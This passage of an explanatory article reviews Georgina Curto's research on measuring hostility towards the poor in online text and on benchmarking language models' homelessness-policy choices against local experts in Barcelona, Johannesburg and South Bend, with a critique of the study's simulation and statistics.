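RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that the team trained on DRAX, scored highest, at 64 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 63 per cent after seeing nine examples. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

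RoBERTa often detected hostility where there was none, labelling more than half of the "none" tweets as direct or reporting, including one about a shelter director and a pharmacist caught dealing opioids. The paper suggests that this performance may already be good enough to track major changes in attitudes after a war or a new policy, but that seems optimistic. The model also misclassified harmless remarks about refugees as contemptuous, because most of the refugee tweets in the data were hostile. If a war made people talk more about refugees, the model's results could therefore show a rise in aporophobia even if attitudes stayed the same.

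### Homelessness in ten American cities

South Bend residents objected to plans for a new homeless shelter, and local non-profits asked for research on the hostility. *What is Behind Homelessness Bias?* (Karr, Smith et al.), a project plan presented at IJCAI in 2025, proposed to test whether bias against homeless people is stronger in racially mixed counties. Jonathan Karr of Notre Dame led the project. Curto had moved to UNU Macau by the time the plan appeared.

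Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025) reported the first results in *Not in My Backyard*, a paper earlier titled *Combating Homelessness Stigma with LLMs*. Curto is the seventh of its eight authors, and the others are all at Notre Dame.

The team collected about 50,000 texts from or about ten cities, five comparable to San Francisco and five to South Bend. Roughly 34,000 were Reddit comments, 9,000 remarks from city council minutes, 4,000 original posts on X and 2,600 paragraphs from news articles. Three annotators labelled about 1,700 of the texts using 16 categories, and one text could belong to several. Nine categories came from an earlier study of tweets about homelessness. The others cover questions, claims, observations, opinions and racism, the last of which the city government suggested.

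The team measured hostility by combining five categories: opposition to having shelters nearby ("not in my backyard"), harmful generalisations, judgements about who deserves help, racism, and rhetorical questions. The last is a doubtful choice because rhetorical questions can also be sympathetic to the poor, such as "Why can't a city this rich house everyone?" The non-profits had pointed to sarcastic questions.

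Hostility was more common on Reddit and X than in news articles and council minutes. Reddit users, who vote posts up or down, scored opposition to nearby shelters highest of the five categories. The larger cities generally showed more hostility than the smaller ones, especially on X and in the news.

The labelling models were not very accurate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given examples, had an F1 score of 65 when the team pooled all its decisions, but only 43 when each category counted equally, because it did badly on rare categories. The team also used GPT-4.1's labels to train ModernBERT, a model small enough to run without sending private data to a company. This raised ModernBERT's equally weighted score to 35, from 25 when it was trained on the human labels alone. The cheaper model is useful to a city or charity, but it may have learned GPT-4.1's mistakes.

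These scores make the finding about opposition to shelters uncertain, since a model that applied that label too freely would exaggerate the opposition. The contrast between social media and council minutes is more plausible, because people speak more carefully at a public meeting. But GPT-4.1 also scored lower on minutes and news than on Reddit, so it may have missed more hostility in those sources.

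The original question about race remains unanswered. Karr and colleagues acknowledge that significant correlations are hard to find with only ten cities, and fewer than 1 per cent of the texts were labelled racist.

### Using bias as a measurement

In her 2024 talk at ELLIS Alicante, Curto argued that researchers, who usually treat bias in AI as a fault to remove, can use the bias in online text to measure widely held beliefs that affect social policy. Software can process far more of this text than researchers can read. In Aalto University's announcement of another talk, *Using AI bias to mitigate poverty*, she described work towards a global index of discrimination against the poor.

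This is compatible with removing bias from AI systems. A company should still stop its recruitment software from penalising poor applicants, but researchers can't measure the prejudice in a text if they remove it first.

The link between language and policy is the least tested part of the argument. The papers cite earlier research finding that people who consider the poor undeserving are less supportive of anti-poverty measures. None of the language studies examines whether places with more hostile posts adopt harsher policies, and the DRAX paper leaves such comparisons to future work. Karr and colleagues found that texts with harmful generalisations were less likely to discuss solutions, and inferred that stereotypes make people less willing to accept solutions. The finding may only mean that short comments rarely contain both a generalisation and a discussion of solutions.

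Another objection is that social media users do not represent a population. Many people have no internet access, and the studies of tweets left out everyone who posts in a language other than English, which matters a great deal in India, Nigeria and Kenya. Curto and her co-authors accept this, but in the crime study they answer that social networks are still a "partial mirror" that can reveal prejudices surveys might miss. In the DRAX paper they call their findings preliminary and propose adding surveys, interviews and a test of unconscious associations. They also concede there that users may hide their real beliefs online, which weakens the claimed advantage over surveys.

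Some evidence suggests that social media reflects local opinion quite poorly. Karr and colleagues estimated that only 15 per cent of the ordinary X users discussing homelessness in San Francisco lived in the city, and 34 per cent of those discussing it in Baltimore lived there. In *Beyond the stats*, Bose, Lupo and colleagues (2024) compared American counties and found that people's perceptions of poverty rose with actual poverty, but the amount of discussion on social media was unrelated to actual poverty. They measured talk about poverty rather than contempt for the poor, so their result does not refute Curto's, but it shows that online discussion can fail to follow what local people perceive.

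An index might work better for following one platform over time, because some of the distortions would stay the same. Even that has become harder since X began charging for its data. Karr and colleagues could afford X posts from only 2025, although their other sources went back to 2015. Anyone who wants to rank countries with such an index should first compare its results with surveys of attitudes in those countries.

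### Work with Nuria Oliver

Curto is also an associate scientist at ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish AI research institute, where she has worked with the computer scientist Nuria Oliver. *Structural Group Unfairness* (Arnaiz-Rodríguez, Curto and Oliver, 2023) measures unequal access to information in social networks by treating each link between two people as an electrical resistor. If two people have only a direct link, the "effective resistance" between them is 1. If they also share a friend, information has a second route, and the resistance falls to 2/3. A person's total resistance to everyone else measures how isolated they are, and comparing groups shows whether, for example, women are more isolated than men. The paper proposes three such group measures and an algorithm that reduces the gap by adding links one at a time, which a platform could do through friend suggestions. Curto and Oliver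 also co-wrote two 2024 papers on content moderation, one about AI image generators and the other about nudity in art, both listed in ELLIS Alicante's *Georgina Curto*.

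## Testing language models on homelessness policy at United Nations University

Curto was an Assistant Research Professor at Notre Dame when she gave a talk in July 2024. By August 2025 she had moved to UNU Macau, and IJCAI's *Responsible AI* listed her as Senior AI Researcher and Team Lead there. The institute does research and training on digital technologies for sustainable development. In spring 2024 it had advertised for senior AI researchers who would each develop a research programme and manage a team, and she may have filled one of those posts.

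She still works at UNU Macau, in a larger role. In late November 2026, its *Experts* staff list gave her title as Head of Research (Acting), so the title on her staff profile is out of date. An older list, *People*, shows the computer scientist Serge Stinckwich as Head of Research. According to a UNU Macau advertisement, the Head of Research works under the director to expand the institute's research programmes.

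Curto and Stinckwich worked on the study *What Would an LLM Do?* with Debarun Bhattacharjya and two research assistants at the institute, Pierre Le Coz and Jia An Liu. They wanted to know whether language models would choose the same homelessness policies as local specialists. They posted the paper in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

### How the team wrote the scenarios

The team built a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, with 170 scenarios. Forty are set in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend and Macau, and the other ten have no particular location. In each scenario, a non-profit organisation faces a dilemma about homelessness and has four policies to choose from.

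The researchers wrote one Barcelona scenario by hand, with advice from specialists, and used it as a template. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate the other scenarios. They instructed it to think like a local expert, to use a real situation or a plausible invented one, and to avoid unlikely events such as large-scale violence in a city with little crime. The team then removed duplicates, corrected factual errors and checked the language for stereotypes.

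In the first Barcelona scenario, the city has €24 million of European recovery money for housing. The non-profit can recommend one of these policies:

- 92 small container flats on city land, with social workers on site
- existing flats in cheaper neighbouring towns, with a fund that guarantees the rent
- 600 temporary rent vouchers, combined with job coaching
- a residents' land trust with 50 cooperative flats, urban farms and arts workshops

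Each policy has a label naming the capabilities it would mainly restore, taken from Martha Nussbaum's list of ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Practical reason means being able to form an idea of a good life and plan for it. Affiliation means living with others and being treated as their equal. The team checked that no capability appeared far more often than the others, so that a preference for bodily health, for example, would reflect the choices made rather than how often the options included it.

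The labels are useful for comparing priorities, but they are coarse. A flat protects health, gives a person somewhere to invite friends and makes it easier to plan. Whoever writes the label has to choose one of these as the main purpose, and a different choice could change what a model or an expert appears to value.

### How closely GPT-4.1 matched the experts

Le Coz and colleagues tested six models, from IBM's small Granite 3.1 to DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1. Each model chose its top policy from four options in every local scenario and ranked all four in a separate task. Except for Granite, the models agreed with one another on the top policy about 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

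Specialists in Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, who all work closely with local non-profits, ranked the policies in ten scenarios from their own city and in the ten without a location. No expert ranked the policies for Macau, where the institute is based.

The team compared whole rankings with Kendall's tau. Four policies form six pairs, and the measure counts how many of these pairs two rankings put in the same order:

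τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Suppose a model ranks four policies A, B, C, D and an expert ranks them A, D, C, B. They agree on the order of the three pairs that include A and disagree on the other three, so tau is (3 − 3) / 6 = 0, even though both rank the same policy first.

The September 2025 version gives these results:

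| Comparison | Scenarios | Same favourite | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert | Local | 50% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert | Local | 60% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert | No location | 20% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert | No location | 60% | 0.33 |
| The two experts | No location | 40% | 0.07 |

The South Bend expert agreed with GPT-4.1 in 60 per cent of scenarios and with the Johannesburg expert in 40 per cent. Each row of the table covers only ten scenarios, so the difference is two scenarios. Random choices would match an expert's favourite in a quarter of cases. Random rankings would give an average tau between about −0.3 and 0.3 in 95 per cent of ten-scenario tests, and only one value in the table lies outside that range. There is some evidence that GPT-4.1's rankings resemble the South Bend expert's, but hardly any that the two experts'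 rankings resemble each other.

The experts agreed so little with each other that it is hard to say what a good score would be. A model that matched the Johannesburg expert's rankings perfectly would differ from the South Bend expert's most of the time. The team describes the experts' rankings as a "gold-standard baseline", but it also told the experts that there was no single correct answer, which seems more accurate.

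For the January 2026 revision, Le Coz and colleagues added a second expert's rankings of local scenarios and reported how far the experts agreed. This helps to separate knowledge of a city from one person's opinions, although two experts are still few. They also replaced ROUGE-L, their original measure for comparing the models' written reasons, with one that compares meaning. ROUGE-L scores shared wording, so two models could give the same reason in different words and get a low score.

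The team found that the models tended to agree more with the experts in Barcelona and South Bend than with the one in Johannesburg. This might reflect a bias towards richer countries, but with so few experts it might equally reflect which ones took part. The four models from companies other than OpenAI generally moved closer to the Johannesburg expert when prompted to consider the location, even in scenarios that already described Johannesburg. Part of the disagreement therefore came from how the researchers asked the question, and a city using such a model could reduce it by adding that instruction to the prompt.

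### Safe parking and a policing surge

In one South Bend scenario about people who live in their vehicles, GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park where they could sleep safely. The local expert preferred grants to help them move into stable rooms. Le Coz and colleagues see this difference as typical. GPT-4.1 tended to pick policies labelled with life, bodily health and bodily integrity, while the experts more often picked those that restored practical reason and affiliation, such as training, peer support and a say in how services are run.

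Both choices are defensible. A car park can protect many people soon, but they remain homeless. Grants can end a person's homelessness if there are rooms to rent and landlords who will accept the tenant, which a local expert is likely to know. If rooms are scarce, the grants may achieve little and GPT-4.1's choice looks better. The disagreement may therefore be as much about the facts in South Bend as about values, and readers cannot tell which from a ranking.

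A scenario about open drug use in Johannesburg fits the pattern less well. The expert's first choice was a surge of "Broken Windows" policing, which cracks down on minor disorder. GPT-4.1 ranked that last and chose a supervised drug-use site, on the grounds that it would save the most lives. The expert put public order first and favoured a policy that resembles the punitive measures labelled aporophobic in Curto's Barcelona simulation, so local knowledge does not guarantee the concern for dignity that the study associates with its experts.

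### The simulation in Barcelona

The team next tested whether GPT-4.1's choices or the local expert's would do more good. They took three scenarios in which the two preferred different policies, including the one about European money, and simulated both policies in the agent-based model of Barcelona that Curto had helped to build. Each simulation had 80 agents and covered about two months in 1,450 one-hour steps. The team ran the model ten times with each policy and ten times with neither, and measured how well the homeless agents' needs were met on a scale from 0 to 1.

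These are the averages for the scenario about European money:

| Needs | No policy | GPT-4.1's choice | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.782 |
| Safety | 0.957 | 0.988 | 0.983 |
| Belonging | 0.821 | 0.842 | 0.785 |
| Esteem | 0.939 | 0.977 | 0.966 |

GPT-4.1's choice did better than the expert's on all four kinds of need in all three scenarios, but in one scenario the two policies never differed by more than 0.003. The main difference elsewhere was in belonging, which the expert's choice lowered in two scenarios. Le Coz and colleagues conclude that policies recommended by language models could better meet homeless people's overall needs.

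The simulation does not support that conclusion, because its results depend on another language model's estimates of what each policy would do. The agents choose actions using a table of how much each action satisfies each need. To introduce a policy, the team gave its text to DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and asked it to edit the table. The prompt instructed it to identify the needs the policy would improve most and to change at least two to four values, usually by 0.01 to 0.03. The agents then acted on the new values.

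The test is less circular because DeepSeek-R1 comes from a different developer than GPT-4.1 and the prompt did not mention who had chosen the policy. But most of the models in the benchmark had similar preferences. If DeepSeek-R1 shares them, it may predict better results for the kind of policy GPT-4.1 prefers and edit the table accordingly. The simulation would then favor policies that language models agree on.

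In the revision, the team argues that its evaluation is not circular, but the argument covers only the ranking task. That task raises a separate concern because GPT-4.1 had mostly written the policies it ranked. The defence is fairly good here, since experts ranked the same policies independently and GPT-4.1's rankings were therefore not judged against its own answers. For the simulation, the team did not use people or outside data to check DeepSeek-R1's estimates against what such policies achieve.

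Statistical tests do not solve this problem. Several of the changes were significant, meaning they were larger than random variation between runs would normally produce, but the tests do not check whether the edited table is correct. If DeepSeek-R1 had misjudged a policy, more runs would only measure the effects of that mistake more precisely.

The table also has no way to represent a home. It lists eleven actions for homeless agents, including begging, sleeping on the street and going to hospital, and the only one that provides any shelter is going to a reception centre. All four policies in the scenario about European money would house people in flats. DeepSeek-R1 could express this only by making existing actions slightly more satisfying, such as by raising the shelter value of the reception centre from 0.70 to 0.73. The 2024 version of the agent-based model had a rule that gave homeless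 agents a home, and a similar rule would have made the test more realistic.

Before any policy takes effect, the homeless agents' satisfaction with safety needs, which include employment and financial security, already averages about 0.96 out of 1. Real homeless people in Barcelona would not report satisfaction that high, and such a high starting score leaves almost no room for a policy to improve it.

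The choice of needs may put the experts at a further disadvantage. The simulation still uses Maslow's categories, which Curto and her Barcelona colleagues had criticised in their work on the capability approach. It has no measure of practical reason, one of the two capabilities the experts favoured most. Two simulated months are also too short to show the benefits of training or a permanent home.

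In a better test, people who run housing programmes would estimate the effects of each policy without knowing who had chosen it. The team could then compare these estimates with DeepSeek-R1's, and both with results from programmes that cities have already tried. Le Coz and his co-authors acknowledge that the simulation covers only one city and some of the policies.

### What a charity could use the models for

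*Street-Level AI*, an independent study from 2025, examined a different use of language models, ranking homeless people by how much they need help, and found the rankings inconsistent. This is compatible with the finding by Le Coz and colleagues that models consistently favour physical safety, because a model can favour safety in general and still be inconsistent in judging which of two people is in more danger.

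Inconsistency also matters more when the model ranks people than when it suggests policies to a charity, which can discuss two different suggestions. If a person's rank drops from one run to the next, they could lose a bed by chance and would probably never find out why.

Curto and her co-authors propose the safer use, in which models supply alternative policies for people to consider, with local experts involved and safeguards in place. The benchmark tests this only indirectly, because it measures how models choose from a list. For a charity that wants ideas, it matters more whether the list contains a good option its staff had not thought of. GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all the options, so the team could ask the experts which were new to them and worth trying.

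All six models date from April 2025 or earlier and have since been superseded, so anyone considering a current model would need to run the benchmark again. The team tested the models only in English, although many people in Barcelona, Johannesburg and Macau mainly use other languages. Newer models would not fix the problems with the simulation. A more capable translator might estimate a policy's effects better, but it would still need a table that includes homes.

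### African research and the IJCAI symposia

Curto's interest in local knowledge extends to who develops AI. She discussed this in a *Nature Africa* article, "Africa Leading the Global Effort for AI That Works for All", and in a 2026 interview about it. According to UNU Macau, she argues that locally led research communities in Africa are developing AI that is more inclusive and better suited to its surroundings. Her main example is Deep Learning Indaba, an organisation that trains and connects African AI researchers. She points to work on health, access to financial services and adapting to climate change.

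She would judge such work by its effect on people's well-being and their communities, as well as by the usual measures of technical progress. This is close to the capability approach. A language model that works in a patient's own language could be better for a clinic, even if it scores slightly lower on an international benchmark.

Curto also wants researchers elsewhere to learn from African work as well as support it. She began organising meetings with this aim at Notre Dame. On 5 and 6 December 2023 she chaired a symposium in Johannesburg for IJCAI, the international AI conference that had given her poverty project an award. It was the first of a series meant to connect the conference's researchers with those in the Global South, according to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Postdoc Georgina Curto chairs IJCAI AI for Good Symposium*. United Nations University describes her as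 a co-chair of the series.

According to the IJCAI programme, students at the second African symposium presented their research and could get advice on publishing in the conference's proceedings. Curto, then still at Notre Dame, was on the panel with Stinckwich, who later became her colleague in Macau.

The third took place in Kigali on 22 August 2025, during the Deep Learning Indaba meeting. The organisers complained that international conferences and journals do not suit the conditions in which African researchers work. They invited selected participants to submit articles for peer review and a special volume of the IJCAI proceedings, and offered some of them grants for later research events or fellowships. According to IJCAI, the day was to end with an agreed plan for collaboration.

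These are practical steps, and holding the meeting at an African event made the visitors guests. But a volume of proceedings mostly helps African researchers enter an existing system. For the exchange to run both ways, researchers elsewhere would also have to change, for example, which problems they study or how their conferences select papers. The claim that Africa leads the global effort is also hard to assess without comparing it with community-based research in, say, India or Brazil.

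Curto's benchmark only partly meets her own standard. Local specialists ranked the policies, and their disagreements with the models are among the most informative results. But an American company's model generated all the Johannesburg scenarios, in English, and the local expert joined after the options had been written. A version closer to her stated views would start with Johannesburg organisations writing the dilemmas and policies.
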